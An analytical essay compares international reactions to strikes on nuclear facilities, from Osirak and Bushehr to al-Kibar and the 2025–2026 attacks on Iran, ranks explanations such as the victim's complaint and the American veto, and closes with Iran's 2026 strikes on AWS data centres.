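The Security Council held an emergency meeting on the afternoon of 28 February. Guterres condemned the American and Israeli use of force and Iran's retaliation. According to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*, the American delegate promised to ensure that Iran could never threaten the world with a nuclear weapon and accused Iran of trying to assassinate Trump. Iran's delegate said that the attackers had hit a school.

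In March the Council adopted Resolution 2817 by 13 votes to none. Russia and China, which could each have vetoed it, abstained. The resolution condemned Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbours but not the American and Israeli attack that had started the war.

Russia had proposed its own draft, which called on all parties to stop fighting without naming any of them. The Council did not adopt it, and the draft would not have condemned the United States and Israel as the Council condemned Israel in 1981.

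A vote for Resolution 2817 did not imply that the original attack was lawful. A state under attack may use force against its attackers, but this does not entitle it to hit energy plants in neighbouring countries. Marko Milanovic, who had seen no legal significance in the unacknowledged strike on al-Kibar, concluded that both the attack on Iran and Iran's retaliation were unlawful. A government that shared this view could hope for the Council to condemn only the retaliation, because the United States would veto a resolution condemning the attack.

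### What governments said about the attack

Western leaders reacted within hours. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), written on the first day, describes the joint statement from Britain, France and Germany as an attempt to keep a distance from the strikes without condemning them. The three governments said they had not taken part and that they cared about regional stability and civilian lives. The prime ministers of Canada and Australia said, in almost identical words, that they supported the United States in acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon.

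Those two statements have no counterpart in the reactions of 1981 or 2007. The positions below are from Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), an analysis from the first weeks of the war.

| Position on the attack | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Open support | Canada, Australia, Ukraine, Albania and the secretary general of NATO |
| Support for its aims, with no judgement on its legality | Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand |
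| Doubt or denial that it was lawful | Spain and Italy; France, which also blamed Iran for the escalation |
| Condemnation of the attack | China and Russia |
| Condemnation of the attack and of Iran's response | The African Union |

Some ministers were unusually frank about the law. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said that classifying the events under international law would have little effect and that this was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies". Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, said that international law was not the only framework for judging the situation. Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, acknowledged that the way the operation was carried out did not comply with the law, but considered it "justified for global security". The Belgian defence minister, Theo Francken, called it "absolutely justified" and left the legal argument to lawyers.

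These remarks are evidence against any claim that the war has changed the law on the use of force. They provide no *opinio juris* for such a change, since Merz and Berendsen declined to call the attack lawful and Prévot said it was not lawful. Canada and Australia came closer to accepting preventive force, but their leaders expressed political support without setting out a legal right that other states could use.

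Governments outside the West were more critical, though Just Security warns against reading every objection as a considered legal view. Some states that condemned the attack on Iran had not condemned Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

### The lawyers who defend the strikes

Most international lawyers considered both the 2025 and the 2026 attacks illegal, but a minority made a serious case that the 2025 attacks were lawful. Michael Schmitt, an American authority on the law of war, was open to treating Israel's June 2025 operation as lawful anticipatory self-defence. Before the 2026 war began, he and two colleagues wrote that a new attack would have no similar justification.

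Others put less weight on imminence. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel fought several armed groups that Iran supported, and Iran itself fired two large salvoes of missiles at Israel in 2024. The *Crossroads* article in Just Security treats Iran as so heavily involved in the groups' attacks that Israel was already defending itself against a continuing armed attack by Iran. On that view, Israel had to show only that its June 2025 operation was a necessary and proportionate part of its defence, not that another attack was about to begin.

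This is a better argument than Dinstein's defence of the Osirak raid, because it relies on recent fighting rather than on the absence of a peace treaty. Ruys's objection to Dinstein is weaker when one country had fired missiles at the other only eight months earlier.

The argument still has two weaknesses. First, the International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* that supplying armed groups with weapons does not in itself amount to an armed attack, so Israel would have to prove closer Iranian involvement. Second, a right to respond to the 2024 missile attacks does not obviously cover a campaign against more than 100 sites the following June. Even lawyers who accept that Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict agree that the strikes had to be necessary and proportionate. Israel's best reply is that the nuclear danger had grown since the missile attacks, but this depends on the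 disputed question of how close Iran was to a weapon.

The argument that the strikes were part of a continuing conflict is much harder to sustain for 2026. Israel justified the killing of Khamenei by saying that it took place "within the context of an ongoing armed conflict". In the strongest version of that claim, set out in Just Security, Iran intended to resume the war when it chose, was rebuilding its nuclear and missile programmes at sites that Israel could not hit, and continued to arm its allies and mount cyberattacks, and Israel again had a last chance to act.

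The same analysis rejects this argument. Israel and Iran had stopped fighting in June 2025, and Israel had also reached ceasefires covering Lebanon and Gaza. None held perfectly, but each brought a sharp drop in major fighting. The June strikes had also set Iran's nuclear programme back, so the danger that most justified the first operation was smaller by the second. Israel might have a further claim if Iran's rebuilding broke the ceasefire terms, but there is no sign that Iran had accepted a binding duty not to rebuild.

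The American case was weaker still, and officials disagreed about what it was. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, presented 47 years of Iranian hostility and support for terrorism as a series of armed attacks. Trump said that Iran was going to attack first. Rubio suggested that Iran might have retaliated against American forces if Israel had attacked alone, which would mean that an ally could create the imminent threat by starting the war. He later withdrew the argument. The White House's formal report to Congress on 2 March did not mention an imminent attack.

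### Illegal but legitimate

Western governments reacted mildly to the 2026 attack even though many lawyers found it unlawful. As a possible explanation, Just Security considers the idea that an attack can be illegal but legitimate, breaking the law for a cause good enough to excuse the breach. Many governments took this view of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, which the Security Council had not authorised. They were similarly lenient about later strikes on Syria over chemical weapons, and about West African interventions in Liberia and Sierra Leone that the Council approved only afterwards.

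In each case the attackers claimed a just cause, and the government or armed groups they fought had few defenders. Iran's rulers had recently massacred protesters and then attacked neighbouring countries. Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, said that international law could not be used to justify "a bloody dictatorship like Iran".

Prévot's statement fits this explanation exactly, because he conceded the illegality and excused it. The explanation fits Canada and Australia less well, since neither conceded any illegality. It also does not quite fit Merz, who seemed to doubt that legality mattered. European governments had been almost as cautious in June 2025, before the massacre and Iran's attacks on the Gulf states, so those events can explain only part of their attitude.

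Critics of the idea object that it lets each government decide which causes are good enough. A common rule on force exists chiefly to prevent that, because a cause that one leader thinks is obviously just may look like aggression to another. Supporters can answer that the Security Council is often paralysed, and that a government with a real enemy cannot be expected to wait indefinitely. But the paralysis that supposedly justified this war also protected the countries that started it, because the United States can veto the Council's resolutions.

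### Self-preservation

The analysis in Just Security also describes the possible return of an older doctrine. In the nineteenth century many writers thought that a state's first right and duty was to survive, and that this right could override its other legal obligations. Governments used the doctrine to justify preventive attacks and interventions in neighbouring countries. The usual view is that the Caroline test narrowed it and the UN Charter replaced it.

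The case for reviving the old right starts from Iran's conduct. For decades Iran's leaders called for Israel's destruction, supplied weapons to groups around its borders, and worked on missiles and nuclear technology. The Security Council did not remove that danger, and under the ordinary law Israel had to wait until an attack had begun or was imminent. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake, and some lawyers take this as a sign that the old right never quite disappeared.

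This argument also depends on the prediction that the threat of massive retaliation would not have deterred Iran's rulers. Ireland and others had questioned the same kind of prediction about Saddam Hussein in 1981. A right of self-preservation would also belong to every state, so Iran could invoke it too, after two nuclear-armed countries had killed its leader and openly hoped for the fall of its government. *Crossroads* itself ends by rejecting the doctrine as too easy to abuse.

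Self-preservation may explain why Israel attacked and why some governments sympathised, but it does not explain why countries whose survival Iran did not threaten, such as Canada and New Zealand, supported the attack or declined to judge it.

### Loyalty to Washington and fear of it

The allies' relationship with the United States is a simpler explanation. Canada had reason to avoid a quarrel with a president who had used tariffs, threats to seize territory and the capture of a foreign leader against those who opposed him. European countries faced an aggressive Russia and would need many years to replace American military protection. The first-day commentary in Just Security calls it hardly surprising that allies held back their criticism in these conditions. It also notes that Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia had voted that same week for a General Assembly resolution supporting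 Ukraine against Russia's illegal use of force.

Spain's experience shows that criticizing the attack was risky. After the United States and Israel started the war, Spain was the first European Union country to speak strongly against the attack. Trump threatened it with sanctions for its legal position, making it one of the first governments to face a threatened penalty over the war.

Fear does not explain every reaction, since Spain spoke out anyway and Italy followed. It also explains silence better than praise like Canada's, because Canada could have issued a statement as guarded as the one from Britain, France and Germany. Merz's remark about partners and allies sounds more like loyalty, and he added that Germany shared many of the attackers' goals but could not achieve them itself. Loyalty, fear and dislike of Iran's government all led to similar public statements, and nobody can say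 how much each contributed without access to private discussions. Historians of the 2007 al-Kibar strike had participants' memoirs to draw on.

### The European Union's statements

The European Union issued more than ten statements on the 2026 war. Sedehi found that in them the Union strongly condemned Iran's retaliation but never mentioned the United States or Israel. He distinguishes this from ordinary silence, because the Union discussed the war in detail and in legal terms but left out how it began.

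States and international organisations have a duty not to recognise as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory rule, such as the ban on aggression. Sedehi argues that the Union may have broken this duty by implying that everything before Iran's retaliation was lawful. He does not claim that its silence changed the law on the use of force. Azaria warns that governments keep quiet for many reasons and that silence should rarely count as acceptance. Sedehi replies that this warning concerns bodies that say nothing, whereas the Union chose what to condemn.

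The duty of non-recognition usually concerns lasting results, such as the annexation of territory, and an air campaign leaves no comparable situation to recognise. Sedehi replies that nobody can coherently reject the result of a breach while accepting the breach itself. But the Union had not explicitly accepted the breach, and disagreement among its members could explain the omission more simply. Its common foreign policy generally requires the agreement of all 27 members, who could agree that Iran should stop firing missiles at the Gulf states but not on whether the attack was lawful. Spain and Italy thought it unlawful, Belgium's foreign minister thought it unlawful but justified, and Germany would not say.

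## Which differences explain the reactions

Seven differences between the Osirak and al-Kibar strikes might explain why governments condemned the first and mostly let the second pass. Inspectors had access to Osirak, whereas Syria had hidden al-Kibar. Israel claimed a legal right to strike in 1981 but kept quiet in 2007. Iraq demanded action, while Syria denied that it had lost anything. Iraq had many friends and Syria had few. The United States voted to condemn Israel in 1981 but helped to keep its secret in 2007. Between the two strikes, the world learned of Iraq's covert programme, the attacks of 11 September 2001 took place, and the United States adopted a strategy in 2002 that claimed a right to strike early. In 1981 Iraq was tied down by its war with Iran, whereas a public quarrel in 2007 might have started a war between Israel and Syria.

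All seven conditions changed between the two strikes, so comparing only those strikes cannot show which conditions explain the different reactions. Other attacks on nuclear sites combined the same conditions in different ways. They include the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 and three lesser-known cases: an Iranian raid on Osirak in 1980, Iraqi attacks on Iran's Bushehr power plant from 1984 to 1988, and the American bombing of Tuwaitha in 1991.

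### Iran's raid on Osirak in 1980

Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980. Eight days later, and eight months before the Israeli raid, Iranian Phantom jets bombed the Tuwaitha research centre. *Document Friday* (2012), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, relays eyewitness reports that two bombs hit the reactor's dome and bounced off. The Iranian raid also damaged the cooling system and the plant that treated liquid radioactive waste. The CIA told American leaders the next day that "only secondary buildings were hit", but about 400 French staff left the country.

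It is unclear how much of the attack Iran had planned. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey of attacks on nuclear sites, Fuhrmann writes that the jets hit Tuwaitha on their way home from another bombing raid. Other accounts suggest that Iran chose the laboratories and spared the reactor because it feared spreading radioactive material.

No international body condemned Iran's 1980 raid on Osirak. The IAEA issued no statement, and the General Assembly did not discuss the attack that autumn, although it was considering a treaty on radiological weapons. Iraq did not raise the matter in any of these bodies that year. Iran played the raid down, and one of its pilots said they might as well have dropped "a sack of rocks".

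People were also confused about who had attacked the reactor, and some newspapers blamed Israel. Saddam Hussein and his commanders discussed attacks on the reactor by Israeli fighters at a meeting that October, according to a transcript held by the Wilson Center (1980). If they believed Israel was responsible, their failure to complain is even more striking, since Iraq complained about Israel within a day in 1981.

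Iran's 1980 raid on Osirak and Israel's 1981 raid are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the record. The site, the victim and the inspection arrangements were the same, and Iraq had largely the same friends. But the 1980 raid did little damage and was part of the Iran-Iraq war, and Iraq did not ask anyone to respond to it.

### Iraq's attacks on Bushehr

Bushehr, on Iran's Gulf coast, was to have two power reactors. A West German company had stopped building them in February 1979, when by Iran's estimate the plant was 85 per cent complete. On 24 March 1984 a missile hit the edge of the site and damaged a workshop. Iran blamed Iraq and asked the IAEA for an emergency meeting of its Board of Governors.

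The IAEA's *Correspondence Between the President of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran* (1984) contains the exchange that followed. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, agreed that attacking a peaceful nuclear installation was "a very serious matter" but found insufficient grounds for a special meeting. He wrote that the plant was unfinished and held no fissionable material whose release could be dangerous. He added that seven weeks had passed and the Board's regular session was less than four weeks away. Osirak had also been unfinished, and its fuel was reportedly not in the reactor, but in 1981 the Board had condemned Israel within five days.

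In a reply that the IAEA circulated, Iraq's representative called the Iranian complaint "totally unfounded and a clear fabrication". Iran offered photographs of missile fragments and asked for inspectors to visit the site. It then tried to put the attack on the agenda of the Board's June session.

The Board refused, according to a letter from Reza Amrollahi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Rajaie-Khorassani (1985) passed the letter to the UN Security Council in *Letter dated 26 April 1985 from the Permanent Representative*. Amrollahi complained of a "pre-orchestrated procedure" in which the American and Iraqi delegates and the Board's chairman acted in "full harmony". This is Iran's account, though the Board took no action against Iraq. Amrollahi also said Blix had often argued that Bushehr was not under safeguards. He replied that inspections would have begun before the plant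 opened, so Iran was being penalised for not having finished it.

Iran reported in a letter circulated by the United Nations (1985) that a second missile attack, in February 1985, had killed a worker at the plant. A third attack followed in March. That year the IAEA's members unanimously adopted a resolution, proposed by Iran, declaring that any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the principles of the UN Charter. Iran quoted the resolution in a later statement circulated by the IAEA. The members did not condemn Iraq for breaking this general rule.

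Iraq was still campaigning over Osirak at the 1985 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where it proposed a text condemning Israel's raid. Iran proposed adding Iraq's attacks on Bushehr, and the dispute threatened to prevent agreement on the conference's final document. The parties eventually attached both countries' positions as separate statements.

According to an Iranian statement circulated by the IAEA, Iraq's ambassador in Bonn said in January 1987 that Bushehr was an important project for Iran and had to be considered "a target for air attack". The following month, Iraq's governor on the IAEA board still referred to an "alleged" attack on the "so-called" power plant (*Statement made by the Governor from Iraq in the Board of Governors*, 1987).

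The deadliest raids came on 17 November 1987. Amrollahi (1987), in *Telex Messages to the Director General from the President*, reported that nine staff members and a foreign expert had died, and that an Iraqi military communiqué had confirmed the attack. The expert was a West German engineer, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Little danger from nuclear plant*. Amrollahi said there was nuclear material at the site, warned of a release like the one at Chernobyl the year before, and asked Blix to condemn Iraq.

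Blix sent condolences and offered a mission of experts, but did not condemn the attack. The IAEA's *Telex Messages to the Director General from the President* (1987) contains his assessment that the small amount of material could not create a significant hazard to the public. Iraq attacked again on 19 November, and Amrollahi blamed the agency's "indifference". The UN Security Council's resolutions on the war called for a ceasefire and did not single out the attacks on Bushehr. Scholars usually count seven attacks up to July 1988, but Iran counted nine in a statement that the IAEA circulated.

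Iraq's purpose in bombing Bushehr is disputed. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995) treats the raids as an attempt to stop an Iranian bomb. Fuhrmann considers them part of a broader campaign against economic and industrial targets, which fits the ambassador's remark better. If Fuhrmann is right, the Bushehr raids are evidence of how governments react to the bombing of a nuclear site, but weaker evidence of how they react to a preventive strike.

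### The American bombing of Tuwaitha in 1991

In January 1991 a coalition led by the United States went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, after the UN Security Council had authorised "all necessary means". The coalition bombed nuclear sites across Iraq, including Tuwaitha. On 23 January General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that Iraq's "two operating reactors" were "both gone" and that the one Israel had destroyed was still out of action. By Powell's account, the United States had therefore struck operating reactors in 1991, although an article in Lawfare calls the American strikes on Iran in 2025 the first on operating nuclear facilities.

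There is no record of any member state complaining to the UN or the IAEA about the bombing. While the air raids continued, Iraq would not even tell the agency whether its inspected material was safe. An American official said the United States might discuss the attacks at the UN but not at the IAEA. Officials also pointed out that Washington had "made no commitments" to spare nuclear sites.

John Major, the British prime minister, defended the campaign in Parliament and listed nuclear sites among the targets "that enable Iraq to make war". Lawyers have since asked how destroying research reactors helped to free Kuwait, although the Security Council's mandate also covered restoring peace and security in the area. Governments that supported the war had little reason to ask this at the time, and Iraq did not press them on it.

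### The seven cases compared

In the table below, "attitudes" shows whether each attack came before or after the changes in attitudes associated with Iraq's covert programme, the 2001 attacks and the 2002 strategy. The last column rates reactions on the scale from open support to a material penalty.

| Attack | Open to inspectors? | Attacker claimed a right? | Victim demanded action? | Victim's friends | United States | Attitudes | Wider war | Reaction |
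|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on Osirak, 1980 | Yes | No | No | Many | No known position | Before | War under way | Silence |
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many | Backed condemnation, opposed sanctions | Before | Some risk | Formal condemnation and a brief material penalty |
| Iraq on Bushehr, 1984–88 | No; disputed by 1987 | No; denied early attacks | Yes | Few | Sided with Iraq, by Iran's account | Before | War under way | No condemnation of Iraq |
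| United States on Tuwaitha, 1991 | Yes | Yes, under a UN mandate | No | Few | Attacker | Before | War under way | Silence; open support from Britain |
| Israel on al-Kibar, 2007 | No | No | No; denied any damage | Few | Kept Israel's secret | After | High risk | Criticism by a few states, later by the Non-Aligned Movement |
| Israel and United States on Iran, 2025 | Yes, but in breach | Yes | Yes | Russia, China and others | Attacker | After | Iran retaliated | Criticism by individual states |
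| Israel and United States on Iran, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Russia, China and others | Attacker | After | Regional war | Open support from some states, criticism by others |

Only Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak led the UN or the IAEA to condemn the attacker. The other attacks were tolerated. On this record, the condemnation of the Osirak raid is more unusual than governments' quiet response to the al-Kibar strike, which is what people usually ask about.

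### Inspection and secrecy

If inspection were the deciding factor, governments would condemn attacks on inspected sites and tolerate attacks on hidden ones. The 1981 debates support this explanation. Ruys records one government after another pointing out that Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had always complied with inspections, while Israel had stayed outside the treaty. Blix's argument about Bushehr also fits, because he treated the plant's lack of safeguards as a reason to do less. For 2007, Chachko suggests that governments may have kept quiet because Syria had plainly broken the rules, with North Korea's help.

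The timing weakens the suggestion that al-Kibar's secrecy explains the silence. Most governments did not know in September 2007 that Syria had hidden a reactor, so this could not have been why they were silent then. At the 2008 USIP panel, the journalist Robin Wright surmised that other states in the region had been unaware of the facility until Israel destroyed it. The secrecy can help explain why nobody reopened the matter after the American briefing of April 2008, but not why the UN Security Council held no meeting in the first weeks after the strike.

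The attacks of 1980 and 1991 count more directly against the explanation that inspections made the difference, because both hit reactors that inspectors visited, and nobody condemned either. Iran's enrichment plants were also under safeguards in 2025, although the IAEA had just found Iran in breach. An inspected site gives the victim's supporters a good argument, which they used in 1981, but it can affect the reaction only if someone makes it.

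### The attacker's claim

A government that openly claims a right to bomb reactors gives others a reason to object, because silence might look like agreement. In 1981, Ireland, Sweden and the European Community all responded to Israel's doctrine as well as to the raid. When no government makes such a claim, others have less to object to and may not be sure what happened.

Avner Cohen, a historian of Israel's nuclear programme, stressed this uncertainty at the USIP panel, where he contrasted the two Israeli raids and called the 2007 strike "still so publicly obscure" ten months after it took place. In an article that summer, Cohen and the proliferation expert Leonard Spector suggested that this lack of openness might account for the silence. Their explanation fits the first weeks particularly well, when Syria said that the bombs had hit nothing and Israel did not comment.

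This explanation fits later events less well. By the time of the panel, American officials had published photographs of the reactor, and Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, had told *Der Spiegel* that he was "horrified by how little protest" there had been. Israel admitted the strike in March 2018. The Arms Control Association's *Israel Confirms Syria Reactor Strike* reported that Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister, said Israel's policy of keeping nuclear weapons from its enemies remained consistent. Few governments responded. But the admission came more than ten years after the strike and included no legal argument, so it is weak evidence of how governments would have reacted to an immediate claim.

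The attacks on Iran are a better test of how much an attacker's silence matters. Israel and the United States claimed self-defence in writing in 2025, and many governments said nothing about whether the claim was sound. Iraq's communiqué of November 1987 drew no condemnation either. An attacker's silence probably makes it easier for other governments to avoid judging an attack, but they have also avoided judging attacks that were openly acknowledged.

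### The victim's complaint

The Security Council rarely takes up an attack that the victim does not want to discuss. In three of the seven cases (Iraq in 1980 and 1991, and Syria in 2007), the victim did not ask an international body to act. None of those attacks led to a Council debate or a resolution against the attacker.

Comparing 1980 with 1981 is especially useful because Iraq behaved so differently over the same site. In 1981 it asked for an urgent meeting, supplied draft resolutions, lobbied to have Israel expelled from the IAEA and kept raising the subject for years. Syria's behaviour also changed. When Israel bombed a site near Damascus in October 2003, Syria asked for a meeting and the Council held one the same day, but in 2007 Syria sent a letter without requesting any action.

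A complaint seems almost necessary for a condemnation, but it is clearly not sufficient. Iran wrote to the IAEA after each attack on Bushehr, supplied evidence, asked for inspectors and also sent its letters to the UN, but received only condolences. In 2025 Iran's request led to a Council meeting but no resolution.

Syria's decision not to press a complaint also needs explaining. Syria had a reactor to hide and few governments to call on, and Russia had reportedly warned it to go no further than a letter. Israel had deliberately left Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, room to deny the damage. Several of the other explanations may therefore have affected the world's reactions by making a complaint look dangerous or useless to Syria.

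### Friends and private approval

In 1981 Iraq had many allies to vote for it in the General Assembly and at the IAEA and to speak for it in the Security Council. Arab governments also had their own reasons to object. ADST, which collects the recollections of American diplomats, describes leaders across the Middle East as shocked by the raid because Israel's ability to strike alone threatened their security too. Weitz notes that Syria, by contrast, had alienated several of those Arab governments by 2007.

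Some commentators went further and interpreted the silence as approval. Muravchik (2007), a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, wrote in *Pre-emption, Israeli Style* that most governments believed Israel had hit a Syrian nuclear project and that none of them was displeased. He argued that virtually every government knew a Syrian bomb would make the world more dangerous, whatever it felt about Israel. Daryl Kimball, who headed the Arms Control Association, also thought the silence signalled some approval, according to Defense Daily's *Silence Signals World Approval Of Israeli Air Strike*.

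This reading is plausible for some governments, but the evidence for it is mostly the silence itself. Muravchik's article appeared on 14 October 2007, the day *The New York Times* first reported that the target was a reactor, so it is doubtful that most governments had known this for weeks. The best-documented private approval came from President George W. Bush, who knew what Israel had bombed. Fuhrmann notes that King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia voiced support for preventive raids on Iran's nuclear sites. This shows that an Arab ruler could favour bombing a rival's programme, but it concerns Iran, not Syria.

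Isolation is also consistent with the reactions to the attacks on Bushehr, when Iran had little support, and on Iraq in 1991. It does not fit the reactions to the 1980 raid, when Iraq had many friendly states to call on but did not, or to the recent attacks on Iran, which has the support of two permanent members of the Security Council.

In the 2026 war the Bushehr plant, by then finished and running, came under attack again. By early April strikes had targeted it four times, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said they "must stop", according to AFP's *IAEA says strikes near Iran nuclear power plant 'must stop'* (2026). Rudaw's *Continued military activity near Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant risks severe accident* reported that Russia, whose state nuclear company had staff at the plant, called the attacks illegal and evacuated another 198 workers.

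Iran wanted the agency to do more. AL-Monitor's *Iran accuses UN nuclear watchdog of inaction, warns of risk from attacks* (2026) reports that Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, told Grossi that inaction "emboldens aggression". Amrollahi had made almost the same complaint to Blix in 1987. Iran had much stronger friends in 2026 than in 1987, and a working reactor was at risk, but Russia and China could not get the Security Council to condemn the United States, which has a veto.

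### The American position

Since the United States can veto any resolution, the Council can condemn an attack only if Washington allows it. Every case is consistent with this. In 1981 President Reagan's government decided to accept harsh words but oppose punishment, and the Council's resolution reflected that position. The United States kept Israel's secret in 2007, and it carried out attacks itself in 1991, 2025 and 2026. If Amrollahi's account is right, it also helped keep Bushehr off the Board's agenda.

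The United States is less able to protect Israel in bodies where it has no veto. In 1981 the IAEA's Board and the General Assembly both condemned Israel even though the United States voted no. The Bush administration's silence in 2007 did not prevent any government from bringing the al-Kibar raid before either body, so the American position cannot fully explain why none tried.

The Board's more recent record suggests that alliances matter there too. InDepthNews' *Radiological Consequences of Military Attacks on Bushehr and Barakah Atomic Power Plants* objects that the Board had condemned Russia over Zaporizhzhya, a Ukrainian power plant occupied by Russian troops since March 2022, but not the bombing of Iran's inspected sites. The cases differ, because Russia seized a large working power plant during an invasion and Iran had breached its safeguards obligations. Even so, Russia's Security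 Council veto did not protect it at the IAEA, while the United States has had enough support there to avoid a similar resolution.

### Changing attitudes and the strategy of 2002

Spector guessed at the USIP panel that Bush's doctrine of pre-emptive war had changed how observers reacted to such attacks. The discovery of Iraq's covert programme in 1991 could have had a similar effect, by making inspections look less reliable and the Osirak raid look wiser. Muravchik thought many governments were pleased in retrospect that Israel had weakened Saddam Hussein before his invasion of Kuwait.

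The 2002 National Security Strategy affected what American officials said. At the April 2008 briefing, an official expressed understanding for Israel's strike and added that the world's most dangerous regimes could not be allowed to acquire the world's most dangerous weapons, an argument Bush had used for years. His administration had publicly claimed a right to strike early, so it could hardly condemn Israel's strike as the Reagan administration had condemned the one in 1981.

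There is much less evidence that the strategy persuaded anyone else. The Non-Aligned Movement rejected pre-emptive self-defence in 2005. A UN panel had considered the argument in 2004 that some threats are too grave to wait for and, as Muravchik acknowledges, answered that a state with such a fear should take it to the Security Council. Even William Taft, the State Department's legal adviser, wrote in a 2003 article defending the invasion of Iraq, quoted by Ruys, that one state may not strike another merely because the other "might someday develop an ability and desire to attack it".

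The invasion of Iraq probably made governments more suspicious of American claims about hidden weapons, since investigators found no stockpiles there. Bush declined to bomb al-Kibar partly because he feared the reaction, which suggests he did not believe the world had accepted his doctrine of preemption.

Governments tolerated the raid of 1980 and the attacks of 1984 to 1988, which also makes it harder to explain the reactions by a change in attitudes. If attitudes had hardened against such attacks by 1981 and softened by 2007, those of 1984 to 1988 should have drawn strong protests.

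Governments were also less united in the 1980s than the 1981 vote suggests. After the Osirak raid, Sweden proposed a treaty ban on attacking nuclear facilities, and India, Nigeria and Pakistan supported it. Pakistan and most developing countries wanted the ban to cover every facility, because a list of protected sites would imply that the rest were fair targets. Sweden and the Netherlands feared that a ban without exceptions would protect weapons programmes. Japan suggested protecting only sites under IAEA safeguards, which would have covered Osirak but not al-Kibar. The talks had faded away by 1993. Castelli finds in *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* that discussions of stronger protection are still stalled despite the attacks on Zaporizhzhya and Iran.

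Many governments already thought in the 1980s that a hidden weapons site deserved less protection than an inspected one. The same view may explain their reactions to al-Kibar.

### The fear of a wider war

Governments may keep quiet about an attack because a public quarrel could push the victim to retaliate. Israel planned its silence in 2007 for this reason, and the United States kept the secret until the danger of retaliation had passed. Russia's reported advice to Syria suggests the same concern. These motives are among the best documented in this history because several of the people involved later described them.

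But they are the motives of governments that knew what had happened and had some influence over what Syria did next. To help avoid a war, a distant government could have called for restraint instead of staying silent, as many did when the Council met in June 2025. The danger then was greater than in 2007, since Israel and Iran were already exchanging missiles, and it led to more public statements. In 1981 Spain warned that such raids could start a large war and gave that as a reason to condemn them.

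Fear of war therefore explains how Israel, the United States and perhaps Syria and Russia behaved. It affected other countries indirectly, by leading the countries that knew the facts to withhold them.

### What so few cases cannot show

Seven conditions that can each be present or absent produce 128 possible combinations, but there are only seven cases to compare. Only the 1981 case ended in formal condemnation, so anything peculiar to it will seem to explain that outcome. Israel's unpopularity is one example. Iraq could draw on years of hostility to Israel at the UN, while Iran had no such hostility to draw on when it complained about Iraq.

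The three lesser-known attacks also differ from the Israeli raids in that each took place during a war, a difference none of the seven explanations covers. The two sides were already bombing each other, and outside governments were more concerned with the war than with any single target. That might explain the silence after all three, so the 1980, Bushehr and 1991 attacks are weaker evidence than they first appear. It cannot explain why reactions differed between 1981 and 2007, because Israel was not fighting Iraq or Syria when it struck.

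The record may also be biased because it includes only attacks that took place. Fuhrmann describes how India planned in the 1980s to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but dropped the plans partly because officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". If governments tend to call off strikes they expect others to condemn, reactions to the attacks that happen will make the world look more tolerant of such strikes than it is.

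The largest gap in the evidence concerns governments' private motives. Historians have memoirs and interviews for Israel and the United States in 2007, and declassified American files for 1981. They have almost no record of whether the Arab, European, Asian and Latin American governments that said nothing about al-Kibar discussed the strike, or of what they said if they did.

### How the explanations rank

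The victim's conduct is the explanation that fits the evidence best. Attacks led to condemnation only when the victim demanded it, and Iraq and Syria each got different reactions when they behaved differently. It is also the only explanation that directly accounts for the Security Council not meeting over the 2007 strike, since no veto could have prevented a meeting.

The American position comes next because it limits what the Council can do once it meets. If Syria had demanded action in 2007, the result would most likely have resembled that of October 2003, when there were many critical speeches but no resolution. Syria's decision not to demand action explains most of the silence, but American protection would probably have prevented a condemnation anyway.

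The third most important difference is how much support the attacked country had from other governments. Its supporters decide votes in the General Assembly and the IAEA, where the United States has no veto, but they are little help if the country doesn't ask for their support. The fourth is whether the reactor was under international inspection. Inspection gave Iraq's supporters their best argument in 1981, and Syria could not use the same argument because it had concealed its reactor, but governments ignored attacks on inspected reactors in 1980 and 1991.

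The attacker's silence and the fear of war rank fifth and sixth. Both mattered in 2007, chiefly because they encouraged Syria to deny its loss and Washington to withhold the facts. Neither explains reactions in other cases well, since governments have tolerated attacks that the attacker openly defended and have spoken out when the danger of war was high.

The change in attitudes explains the least. Governments were tolerating attacks on nuclear sites well before 1991, and few outside Washington openly endorsed the 2002 strategy. Attitudes may have changed more since then, as Canada and Australia publicly supported the 2026 attack on Iran, but that support came nearly twenty years after the al-Kibar strike and so can't explain the silence about it.

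## How the world might react to strikes on AI data centres

Armed forces first bombed commercial data centres in 2026, to hurt their enemies in two ongoing wars. No government is known to have attacked one to stop the development of an AI system, but several writers have predicted or proposed such strikes, often reasoning from the history of nuclear weapons.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

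On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out storage and computing power. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, possibly by a drone that hit something nearby. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes these in *Clouds of war* (2026) as the first documented military attacks aimed at commercial data centres. They are also thought to be the first direct strikes on one of the big American cloud companies, according to Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026).

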